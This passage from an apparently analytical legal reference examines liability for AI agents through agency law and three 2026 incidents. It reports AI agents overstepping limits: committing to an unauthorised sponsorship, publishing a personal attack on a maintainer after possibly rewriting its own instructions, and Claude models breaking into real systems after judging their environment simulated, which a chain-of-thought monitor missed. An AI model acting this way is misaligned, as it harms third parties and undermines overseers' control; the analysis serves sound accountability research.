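*Acting with AI* compares a user who sets only the goal to a contractor's client. If courts accepted this comparison, the user would generally not be liable for the AI agent's wrongs. A company that deployed an AI agent and left it alone might then claim the same protection.

Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that because a principal is less likely to be liable for a more autonomous agent, operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". This would leave victims worst off when operators had been most careless.

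Agency law partly stops companies from avoiding liability by supervising their AI agents less, because a right to control counts even if nobody uses it. A company therefore gains no protection by ignoring its approval screen. But it could leave the screen out, which would reduce both its right to control and the control it exercises. This incentive to give up control is worse for software than for human contractors. Reid was independent because he had his own studio and trade, but an AI agent's independence comes from being configured that way, possibly by the same company that wants to avoid liability.

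Kolt also quotes Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. California's AB 316 applies a similar idea by stopping defendants from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The comparison with contractors has another weakness. When a court decides that a client is not liable, the victim can normally sue the contractor. That right may be worthless, as it was for the man injured outside the Guildford pub, but an AI agent never has any money. Supporters of the comparison can reply that the real contractor is the company behind the software. This is reasonable if the company is large and runs the service itself, but it helps less when the deployer is a small firm or when a user runs a downloaded model without any company's involvement.

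Clients can also be liable for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising a contractor. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list negligent supervision, which means failing to take reasonable steps to monitor or control someone. Kolt proposes a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under that rule, a company might be liable because it left out every approval screen. This is probably the best answer to Oliver's warning, since it makes careless supervision a reason for liability instead of a way to avoid it.

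The Restatement limits negligence to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Close supervision may remove much of the benefit of delegating. Kolt quotes Rebecca Crootof and two colleagues on the basic difficulty of asking people to monitor systems that are supposed to outperform them.

Reed and colleagues find much the same incentive in regulation. A firm that monitors its AI systems closely creates evidence of what it knew and may have to intervene, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. A negligence rule therefore has to consider what a firm should have found out as well as what it knew.

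### Principals the user cannot see

In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user asks an AI agent for an item that costs less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has stayed within the user's limit, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A list of factors could easily suggest that the user was in control, since the user chose the item, set the price limit and received an item that matched the request.

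The example is not far-fetched. Cheong and colleagues report a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers the "shadow principals" of AI agents. Developers have lasting and extensive but incomplete influence over what an AI agent does, and much of this influence is hidden, although the AI agent is supposed to act for the user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had earlier used the same term for developers, platform providers and advertisers. Lee thinks agency law does not yet have adequate tools for shadow principals, but would adapt its existing tools rather than abandon them.

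Agency law allows more than one principal. A human agent may serve several if they all consent, and in *Viasystems* two firms were liable for the same fitter's mate. The law also covers hidden principals. Desai and Riedl explain that a seller who does not know that a buyer is acting for someone else can hold the buyer to the contract. This gives the seller somebody to sue and the buyer a reason to disclose the principal. Neither benefit is available if the buyer is software. Lee's problem is also broader, because developers' influence may be hidden from the user, who is supposed to be the principal.

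People with no right to control an AI agent can sometimes still direct it. Cheong and colleagues describe AI agents that disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other sensitive information after a stranger said that a request was urgent. The stranger exercised control, and a court should count that against the stranger. But it would be odd for that to excuse a deployer who gave the AI agent access to the emails without a reliable way of checking who was asking.

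Shared control is manageable in injury cases because a court can divide the damages, as the jury did in *Benavides*. It is harder to deal with in contract law, because the hotel in Florida either has a contract with the traveller or does not. A list of factors might show that the traveller, deployer and developer each had some control over the booking without settling whether the traveller is bound by it.

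### Power on paper and in practice

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, worried about machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". He feared they might act too quickly for anyone to intervene. A person may therefore have all three powers that a right of control presupposes and still be unable to use them. The table gives examples, based on obstacles described by Kolt and by Cheong and colleagues.

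| Power | What a person can do on paper | What may prevent it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the work | Read the results and the log | The AI agent works too fast, or the quality of its decisions is hard to judge |
| Give instructions | Set limits in the request or the system instructions | The model misses some of them, especially in long or complex tasks |
| Revoke authority | Stop the AI agent or withdraw its permissions | The act is already complete, or stopping the system would be very costly |

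Practical ability to control the work does not always matter for human workers. The shipping company's directors did not know how to navigate, but the captain was still their employee. Formal power over such a person has some effect even if the holder knows little about the work, because the captain knows roughly what the company wants, can ask when in doubt and may lose the job for ignoring an order. With software, formal power has an effect only if somebody has built a mechanism for exercising it.

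Desai and Riedl reply that engineers can build such mechanisms and often already have. Their argument relies largely on APIs, the defined channels through which one program asks another to do something. If a user tells an AI agent to buy two pints of blueberries from a particular shop for at most $4 a pint, the agent can do so only if the shop's system accepts the order, and the shop can use the API to enforce limits. Developers can also make software report to its user, and software has much less room to disobey than an employee does. Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, and would train models to show loyalty to their users.

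This account is convincing for ordinary online shopping, but less reassuring about an AI agent that does not use the permitted channel, such as the one that broke into a server to get Alice's details. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 newspaper report that an OpenAI AI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. The proposal also covers what companies should build in more detail than who should pay if they have not built it.

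Reed and colleagues are more pessimistic about human oversight. They argue that it means little unless the overseers can see and understand what the system is doing and have both the authority and the practical capacity to act. Overseers may also be unaware of weaknesses the developer has already found. A company can therefore have a monitoring policy, a trained supervisor and a stop button but little real control.

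### What regulators have done

Data protection authorities have nonetheless held organisations responsible for their automated systems without first working out how much control the organisations had over each decision. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch regulator dismissed this defence because an organisation is responsible for deploying a decision-making system and using its output.

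European data protection law places duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing an AI agent is a decision about how to process the data, so the organisation cannot disown what the agent does afterwards. Control still matters, but it is judged by the decision to deploy the agent, so nobody needs to show that the organisation could have stopped a particular act.

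In practice the responsibility is less strict than it sounds, because regulators tend to be lenient with organisations that follow their guidance. Reed and colleagues think it is closer to a demanding form of due diligence than to an absolute duty. Britain's financial regulator had seemed unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but its 2026 Mills Review left the issue to future reform.

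Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible, while making developers and deployers answer for risks in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Primary responsibility is easier to justify for a bank than for Alice, because a bank can test an AI agent, negotiate with its supplier and decide not to use it for risky work. Alice could do little more than choose a product and tell it to ask her first.

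### Which premises survive

A court can still use the right to control to decide whether an agency relationship exists, but only between persons. It can ask whether LitAI agreed to act for an author and whether the author could direct it. It cannot find an agency relationship between the author and the software, however many facts resemble those of employment. The court can observe the facts in these cases, and some match those of employment, but a company's written terms may carry too much weight.

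The argument is weakest on attribution, because control does not show whether an act was authorised. The usual test for employees is also poorly suited to AI agents. Cheong and colleagues point out that courts often decide whether an employee acted within the scope of employment by looking at human failings and personal motives. Skelton fell outside that scope because he acted on a grudge. An AI agent that breaks into a server to finish a booking has no grudge and is still pursuing the user's task, so a test based on motive would put almost everything it does within scope. Facts about control may help show what the user or deployer permitted, but a court needs another rule to decide whether that person is bound.

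The premises are most reliable when a court is deciding who had the power to prevent or stop a particular act. Logs can show who gave an instruction, who set a permission and whether anyone received a warning. The court can then ask what each party could realistically have done, as long as it does not treat the existence of a stop button as proof that someone could have pressed it in time.

Kolt similarly proposes allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources for remedying it. The evidence would include access to safety tests, the ability to change the AI agent's design or operation, and technical and financial resources. Considering the ability to prevent harm fits the law of negligence well, but considering resources for remedying it needs a separate justification, since in *Cox* Lord Reed rejected the ability to pay as a reason for liability.

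Under the first part, Alice would bear little responsibility, and Company Y would bear much more because it left out an approval step. The developer's responsibility would depend on whether it knew, or should have known, that the model sometimes ignored such instructions.

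## Factor lists for AI agents, applied to three incidents

Kolt would allocate liability partly by each party's ability to prevent harm, but a judge would still have to decide which facts show that ability and what to do when those facts conflict. Scholars proposed several lists of factors to guide that decision in 2026. Three real incidents from the same year test these lists harder than the example of Alice's assistant does, because some of the records are missing and the people involved disagree about what happened.

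### Four questions for the interaction log

An interaction log is the time-stamped record of an AI agent's instructions, tool calls, approvals and outputs. In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao of Stanford University makes it the main evidence, partly because it is hard to prove what a user meant by a vague request, and researchers cannot yet interpret a model's internal workings well enough for a court to rely on their findings.

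Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. Two people moving a piano share an activity if each intends that they do it together, their plans fit together, and both know this. Software cannot meet these conditions, but it can imitate them well enough that users trust it as they would a colleague and stop checking its work. Yao wants courts to find the point at which the AI agent's work no longer fitted anything the user had planned.

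To do this, a court would take the particular step that caused the harm and ask:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means normally connect to an end?
3. Was the step within the AI agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the AI agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or takes place outside the user's ordinary environment.

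If a human set the goal and the log connects that goal to the step, but nobody authorised the step, Yao treats the AI agent like an independent contractor who chose the means. The user is generally not liable unless they controlled or knowingly approved those means. If the log shows no such connection, or the AI agent took up a new aim that the user never saw, Yao calls the step drift and compares it to an employee's frolic. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design, so the victim need not prove carelessness.

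Crossing a high-risk boundary means only that the AI agent should have asked first, and does not affect this sorting. When Alice's assistant broke into a server, for example, it was still pursuing the goal she had set, so the break-in would count as a contractor's choice of means, however outrageous.

Yao redirects liability from this imaginary contractor to the developer or deployer that gave the AI agent unrestricted powers. Liability for drift also falls on the developer. How an incident is classified therefore often matters less for who pays than for what the victim has to prove and whether the user shares the blame.

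Yao says a developer, a deployer or a tool provider "may" be liable for failing to restrict an AI agent, but does not assign weights for dividing liability between them. It is also unclear how closely a step must be connected to the goal, and almost any step can look like a means to a broad goal. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme against court decisions.

The sorting also does not suit every harm. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT gave advice and the lawyers acted on it, so Yao would instead ask whether ChatGPT made its uncertainty clear and whether the lawyers checked its output.

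### When conduct counts as intentional

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay propose five factors for a different purpose, which is to help a court decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. That question matters in contract, tort and criminal law. They argue that the law has never depended on looking into anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), for example, a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller insisted he had been joking, because his words and conduct had looked serious. A court could similarly call software's conduct intentional without believing the software is conscious.

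The case for doing so is stronger when these factors are present:

- Autonomy and initiative: the system chose its own strategy, and what it did was far removed from what anyone had told it to do.
- Goal persistence: it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing the same objective.
- Inducement of reliance: its designers built it in a way that predictably wins trust or emotional attachment.
- Opacity: nobody can explain or reconstruct its behaviour, including its designers.
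- Deployment context: it operates in a high-risk field such as healthcare or finance, or deals with children or other vulnerable people.

These factors do not identify who controlled the system. In Gervais and Nay's experiments, AI agents kept to their original objective in all fifty trials in which things repeatedly went wrong. That is good evidence of persistence, but the agents' persistence would look the same whether the objective came from a user, a deployer or a stranger. Inducement of reliance and deployment context at least point to choices a company made.

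Opacity is an odd item on the list, because the inability to explain an act is normally a reason to doubt that it was intentional. Gervais and Nay include opacity because victims would otherwise have to prove a specific human intention that the system makes impossible to trace. This is a reasonable concern about fairness, but it has little to do with whether the conduct was purposeful.

The list is more useful for stopping companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy, which each company involved can do if the law treats the system's actions as having no legal significance. Gervais and Nay would attribute the conduct to humans and divide responsibility according to what each party decides: developers shape the system's behaviour, deployers choose its safeguards, integrators fit it into a workflow, and users choose whether to rely on it. They do not say how large each share should be. They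 also do not rank their five factors or say how many are enough, although they would accept a lower threshold in high-risk settings. The same conduct might count as intentional in a tort case but not in a criminal one, which they consider an advantage.

### A graph of human contributions

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) comes closest to weighing the parties against one another. It uses three characteristics of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it. What the system is built to achieve is evidence of their intent, what it can predict is evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how careful they were.

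For safeguards, Mukherjee and Chang rely on a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a confirmation screen takes up time worth 50 cents to each traveller and would prevent all booking mistakes. Without it, one booking in 500 goes wrong, with an average loss of $400. *P* × *L* is then 80 cents per booking, which is more than the 50-cent burden, so the deployer should have included the screen. Courts usually have to guess at *P* and *L*, but Mukherjee and Chang point out that an AI system's own risk scores may help to supply them.

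They then draw a graph whose points are people, organisations and AI agents, and whose arrows show how one influences another. Each arrow has a type (such as a user's prompt or a design choice) and a weight (Heavy, Moderate or Light). A court follows the arrows back from the AI agents to people and companies.

In the main example, a user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches other AI agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Suppose the developer built CreatorBot to gather data as fast as possible, saw this kind of copying in its own tests and installed only a weak filter. The developer's arrow would then be Heavy, and the user's would be Light if the user only wanted a report. If the user had told CreatorBot to bypass the access restrictions on a named competitor's website, the user's arrow would be Heavy too.

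The weights depend heavily on judgment. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a single internal email about a risk might justify a Moderate weight, while a Heavy one might require a pattern of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons. They would also accept numbers from one to five in place of these labels. However, they do not rank the three characteristics, so judges could disagree about a developer that knew of a serious risk and took expensive but inadequate precautions. Two Heavy arrows also do not translate into percentages like those the jury assigned in *Benavides*. Courts would have to decide separately whether the conduct caused the harm and how much money is due.

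Their other article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, is in some tension with the graph because it argues that human and AI contributions can be too entangled for anyone to separate. For tort law, it recommends strict liability or no-fault compensation, which don't require separating those contributions. Mukherjee and Chang present *Operational Agency* as a more cautious option for courts that still look for fault, and reply that design documents, safety tests and risk logs are available even when an AI agent's exact path is not. That reply is fair for a developer's choices before release, but less convincing for a long exchange in which the user, the deployer's instructions and the model all influenced the final step.

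### An illustrative list of seven factors

Together with the older control tests, these proposals suggest the following list. It is this reference's own illustration, and no court has adopted it.

| Factor | Evidence | Party it usually points to |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | The request, standing instructions and scheduled tasks | The user, or a deployer that wrote the standing instructions |
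| Who chose the means | The recorded plan, the tool calls and the level of detail in the instructions | Whoever specified the step; if nobody did, no human directly |
| Who granted permissions and credentials | Account settings, access keys and spending limits | The deployer, or a user who connected an account |
| Who could watch | Alerts and live records, and who received them in time | Usually the deployer |
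| Who could stop it | Stop controls, powers to withdraw access, and the time available | Anyone who could have acted before the harm |
| Who approved the step | The confirmation request, what it displayed, and the reply | The user who approved it; the deployer, if it never asked |
| Who benefited | Fees, and the value of the completed task | The user, the deployer or both |

Benefit is on the list because it matters in vicarious liability, but it is not evidence of control. A court that only wants to know who could have prevented the harm should ignore it.

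### The sponsorship at Davos

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend, according to *Acting with AI*, which draws on a *New York Times* report from March 2026.

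Heyneman might have two disputes, one with the organisers over whether he owed 24,000 francs and one with the AI agent's deployer over who should bear the cost of the mistake. The seven factors are mostly relevant to the second. In the first, a court would also consider what the businessman could reasonably believe about the AI agent's authority, and he presumably could not see its instructions or settings.

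Yao classifies the sponsorship as a contractor's choice of means, because the AI agent chose it to reach the goal Heyneman had set. A general request to arrange access did not authorise a five-figure commitment. The developer, deployer or tool provider might be liable if the AI agent could agree to payments without a spending limit or an approval step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the AI agent general authority to spend money or make contracts.

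The factors conflict in this case. Heyneman set the goal and would have benefited from achieving it, but he neither chose nor approved the sponsorship. He could have stopped the AI agent at any time before he went to bed, but at that point there was not yet anything to stop.

A log could resolve much of the conflict. If it showed that the AI agent asked for approval at 3 a.m., received no reply and went ahead anyway, the deployer would have built an approval step that did not work. If it showed that Heyneman had switched on a setting that clearly allowed spending without confirmation, the deployer would have a much better defence. If there was neither an approval step nor such a setting, the deployer's design is the main problem, and it matters little that Heyneman was asleep.

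### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a code change that might make the library slightly faster. PC Gamer reports that Shambaugh rejected it because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. According to Willison (2026), the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun had written the post, and nobody knew who was running the agent.

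Shambaugh investigated the account himself, using public data from GitHub, where the exchange took place. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the 1,100-word attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the software was working autonomously at the time. The data did not show whether somebody had told the software beforehand to hit back at critics.

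The person running the AI agent, its operator, then came forward anonymously. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints Shambaugh's later post, which quotes the operator's statement. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The AI agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator had told it to keep a blog. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the AI agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

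The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement is carelessly written. Read literally, one clause means that the operator told the AI agent what to say, but the surrounding clauses suggest that the word "not" is missing. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised. Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted and noted that the AI agent had kept running for six days after the attack.

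A text file described the AI agent's personality. It called the agent a programming god and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Have strong opinions", but also an instruction not to be an "asshole". The standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared. The operator is the obvious person to blame whoever wrote the line, but the fault would be different. If the operator wrote it, the operator had made the agent likely to quarrel. If the agent added it, the operator had let the agent rewrite its own instructions and had not checked the changes.

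Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the software acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI agent. In the first case, the operator set the goal, granted the permissions and could have watched the AI agent or stopped it. In the others, a human also chose or approved the attack. The factors therefore point to the operator in every scenario, but the operator would be much more culpable if the attack was deliberate.

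Yao divides this incident into three stages. First, the operator delegated an open-ended task, as a contractor's client might. Second, the AI agent drifted when it wrote the attack. Third, the attack was published without review, which raises a question about the system's design. It is doubtful that the second stage was drift. Shambaugh thought the AI agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code, and if so, the attack was a means to the operator's goal rather than a new aim. The classification affects liability because Yao's rule for drift would release a user, even one who had told the AI agent not to ask questions.

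Yao partly avoids this result by making the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether there were warning signs. This test is closer to ordinary negligence than to the law on frolics, and it suits the case better. Yao also thinks that users can bear more of the blame if they make an informed and specific decision to relax control. But a general instruction to send replies automatically would not excuse a company whose product lacked further safeguards and published false accusations.

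The companies that trained the models had less control here than usual. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the AI agent was doing. A developer might still be at fault if its model readily writes personal attacks, but the developer had little chance of noticing this attack.

### The Claude tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it could carry out cyberattacks. In four incidents in 2026, Claude models that were supposed to be working in a simulation gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outsiders. The models had internet access, although their prompts said they did not. Anthropic reports in a September 2026 assessment that the same evaluation partner had built all four tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already identified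 this partner as the company Irregular.

Anthropic filled three of the usual roles, since it developed the models, deployed them in the tests and gave them their task. It also ran them without the cybersecurity safeguards that ship with its products, because the tests were meant to measure what the underlying models could do. Irregular supplied the environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that, for one scenario, its engineers chose a company name that they believed was fictional but that matched a real internet domain.

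Permissions are usually a helpful factor, but in this case neither company meant to grant internet access. Anthropic attributes the access to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular also calls it unintentional and promises clearer documentation of each test's setup. Either company could have checked the connection before the tests began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that test, the model had internet access by design, so the permissions factor points to whoever made that choice.

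The two companies also describe the instructions differently. According to Anthropic, none of the prompts said which systems were in scope for the exercise or limited where the model could search. Irregular says that in the scenario with the real company's name, the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, and that a few models went outside without being told to. Both accounts can be true, because telling someone where to look does not forbid them to look elsewhere. But Anthropic's account emphasizes a limit that people failed to write, and Irregular's what the models did.

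Both companies could have monitored the tests. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was often time to intervene. Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review of the records by either company might have revealed the problem sooner. Irregular says that records of simulated attacks are full of suspicious activity, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That makes a missed incident more excusable, but it also suggests that a company should not rely on monitoring alone when it could cut off internet access.

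Anthropic could clearly stop the tests. On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, it began reviewing its records and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations. The outsiders could not stop anything. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed that anyone had entered their systems.

Yao's questions would put these incidents in the contractor category, since Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task they were given. Gervais and Nay's factors point fairly clearly to intentional conduct, because the models chose their own methods and persisted for hours. But a finding of intent does not help an injured company choose between Anthropic and Irregular.

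Mukherjee and Chang's approach is more informative. Early in one run, the model wrote that a planned step would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Mukherjee and Chang treat such warnings as evidence of what a developer should have foreseen. But a warning written mid-run helps a company only if someone is reading it or an automatic system can act on it. Anthropic had already observed milder forms of the same behaviour in its models and described them in published reports, which is better evidence of what it should have foreseen.

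Anthropic's explanation changed as it studied the records. On 30 July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. In September, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly. The change matters for responsibility because Anthropic and Irregular share an operational failure, but only Anthropic trained the models.

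Irregular thinks the incident in its scenario reveals little about any specific model, because most leading models could easily have attacked the real target. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise calls the incidents a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, and notes that three AI companies had breaches involving one supplier. But Anthropic's later experiments suggest the choice of model also matters. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

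Anthropic said in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible attitude for preventing the next incident, but Anthropic was talking about engineering, and its statement is little help in predicting how a court would divide liability.

### Where the factors agree and where they split

The next table applies the illustrative list to the three incidents. For the attack on Shambaugh, it assumes that the operator's account is true.

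| Factor | Davos | Shambaugh | Claude tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Heyneman | Operator | Anthropic, using Irregular's scenarios |
| Chose the means | No human | No human | No human |
| Granted permissions | Depends on the settings | Operator | Neither company on purpose |
| Could watch | Perhaps the deployer; Heyneman was asleep | Operator | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Could stop it | Deployer, through a limit or approval step | Operator | Anthropic and Irregular |
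| Approved the step | Nobody | Nobody; the operator did not want to be asked | Nobody |
| Benefited | Heyneman, and the organisers if he paid | Operator, if only from the experiment | Anthropic, and Irregular as its supplier |

In all three incidents, no human chose the means or approved the harmful step. Control over the manner and means of work is central in employment law, but here it does not distinguish between the parties. The reason nobody approved the step is more useful. Heyneman may never have had the chance to approve it, the operator had declined that chance in advance, and Anthropic and Irregular did not expect the models to reach anything that would need approval.

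The factors agree most clearly in Shambaugh's case because one person was both deployer and user. Someone who runs an AI agent on their own machine will normally set its goal, grant its permissions and be able to watch and stop it. The rows therefore repeat a single fact, as many of the factors did in *Reid*, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests.

The factors conflict most sharply in the Davos incident, because the user, Heyneman, wanted the result, but the deployer was probably best placed to stop the agent from getting it this way. The list gives no basis for choosing between these considerations, so a judge who thinks people should bear the risks of tasks done for their benefit could leave the loss with Heyneman, while one who looks for the party that could most easily have prevented the loss would probably choose the deployer.

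In the Claude tests, the factors distinguish Anthropic and Irregular from the outsiders much better than they distinguish the two companies from each other. This may be enough for an injured outsider, who could sue both. How the companies split any damages would depend more on their contract and on who was supposed to check the internet connection.

### When the log is missing

When a record is missing, courts can already draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the record would have hurt the party who should have kept it. They can also shift the burden of proof, so that this party must show it was not at fault. Yao would use both against a developer or deployer that controlled the logging and kept incomplete or self-serving records. Yao also treats the lack of a proper log as evidence of a defective design. Otherwise, the company most likely to be liable could benefit from its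 own poor records.

This rule would work well for the Davos sponsorship if the deployer held the log. A court could assume that the AI agent never asked Heyneman for approval, and could resolve any doubt about the settings against the deployer. But an inference can only supply a specific missing fact, so the court would still have to decide how large Heyneman's share should be. If a court shifted the whole burden whenever a log was incomplete, the rule would come close to strict liability for bad record-keeping.

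Gervais and Nay would go further and allow an adverse inference against a company that controls a system's deployment but cannot explain the system's behaviour, even if the records are complete. Anthropic, for example, kept full transcripts but could not find a single root cause for Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Few developers could explain such behaviour better, so this version would work more like a general rule in favour of victims than a penalty for missing evidence.

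Complete logs also have to be found and understood. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the fourth incident because it did not include the transcripts containing that incident. A second search started with about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found no further cases of similar severity. An automated monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning failed to detect the Claude Mythos 5 incident even with the right transcript, because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated.

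To look beyond that reasoning, Anthropic reran its models from partway through the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 stood down only when the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous. A court could not learn this from the log, and an opponent would need access to the models to repeat the experiment. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its transcripts and staff so that METR can conduct its own investigation. Courts might need similar arrangements when a defendant holds both the evidence and the means of interpreting it.

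The records in Shambaugh's case are much worse. He has the public activity on GitHub but not the operator's private messages or the editing history of the personality file, which he had asked for. The AI agent commented that its operator did not tell it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack, but The Shamblog warns against relying on that comment because it is confused. An adverse inference against the operator would be reasonable, since the operator could have kept the messages and the file's history. However, a court can draw one only against a defendant the victim can identify, and the operator is still anonymous. Shambaugh has therefore called for rules that would make AI agents traceable to the people running them.

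## How predictable factor tests are

A legal test is predictable if people can foresee its result before they act, using the facts they have at the time. Long before the AI agent contacted anyone in the Davos negotiations, its deployer had to decide whether to build in a spending limit. To decide, it needed to know how a court would treat a missing limit, and even a perfect log of the negotiations would have come too late to help.

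Most research on factor tests measures how well a judge's findings explain the result afterwards, not how well a party could have predicted it beforehand. Researchers collect published decisions, record what the judge found on each factor, and check how often those findings match the result. A party who has not yet acted must also predict the findings. Suppose a company can forecast each of eight findings correctly nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are independent of one another. It will get all eight right only about 43% of the time. Some mistakes would not change the result, but the company could still be unsure of the result even with a perfect formula for deriving it from the findings.

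Wrongly predicting the result of a factor test can be expensive. *An Empirical Assist In Resolving The Classification Dilemma Of Workers* (Webb, Englebrecht and colleagues, 2008) describes how Microsoft treated several hundred workers as independent contractors until the IRS decided in 1990 that they were employees. Some of them then sued to join the company's retirement and stock purchase plans, and Microsoft settled in 2000 for $97 million.

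### What Vacca counted

In *Reid* and *Darden*, the U.S. Supreme Court defended the agency-law factors partly on the ground that they would make results predictable. Vacca tested this by looking for every case in which a court or agency had used those factors to decide whether someone was an employee under one of seven federal statutes. For each statute, the search ran from when the test became established to February 2018, and it found 546 cases in total. For each case, Vacca and two research assistants recorded the result, which way each factor pointed, and whether the judge gave any factor more or less weight than the others.

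The table shows how well the most famous factor, the right to control the manner and means of the work, did under each kind of law. The last column counts a case as a failure if the judge did not discuss control.

| Area of law | Cases | Discussed control | Control matched the result | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | 199 | 134 | 126 | 63% |
| Copyright | 51 | 41 | 24 | 47% |
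| Pensions | 53 | 37 | 34 | 64% |
| Workplace safety | 60 | 48 | 46 | 77% |
| Discrimination | 183 | 153 | 139 | 76% |

In the 199 trade union cases, courts and the federal labour board discussed control only 67% of the time and decided the other 65 cases without mentioning it. Where they discussed it, control matched the result in 126 cases, or 94%, and pointed the other way or was unclear in the other eight. Leaving control out doesn't always count against the test, since the parties may have agreed about it or had no evidence on it. Still, a company that planned around control alone would have had no answer in about a third of these cases.

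In copyright cases, control predicted the result less well than a coin toss. How the hirer paid the worker, whether it provided employee benefits, and how it treated the worker for tax were much better predictors. Vacca found that in 86% of cases, more than half of those three factors that the judge discussed pointed to the actual result. The same three factors are key parts of a narrower test, limited to formal, salaried employees, that the Supreme Court had rejected in *Reid*. Judges applying the official test seem to have ended up close to the rejected one.

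This pattern from copyright cases predicts results poorly in other areas of law. Under workplace safety law, tax treatment matched the result in only 42% of the cases that discussed it, and benefits in 53%. The parties' own description of their relationship matched the result in 89% of the discrimination cases that mentioned it, but in only half of the copyright ones. Vacca thinks the description should matter more in copyright cases than in discrimination cases, because people may bargain over who owns a copyright but should not be able to sign away protection from discrimination.

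Control's good results also call for caution. Vacca notes that this factor mostly repeats the question the judge is trying to answer, so their agreement is unsurprising. The factor's result also depends on how the judge describes the job. A hirer who sets a courier's route is controlling the details of the work if the job is to deliver parcels, but is only specifying the result if the job is to deliver parcels by that route.

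### Formulas that fit almost every case

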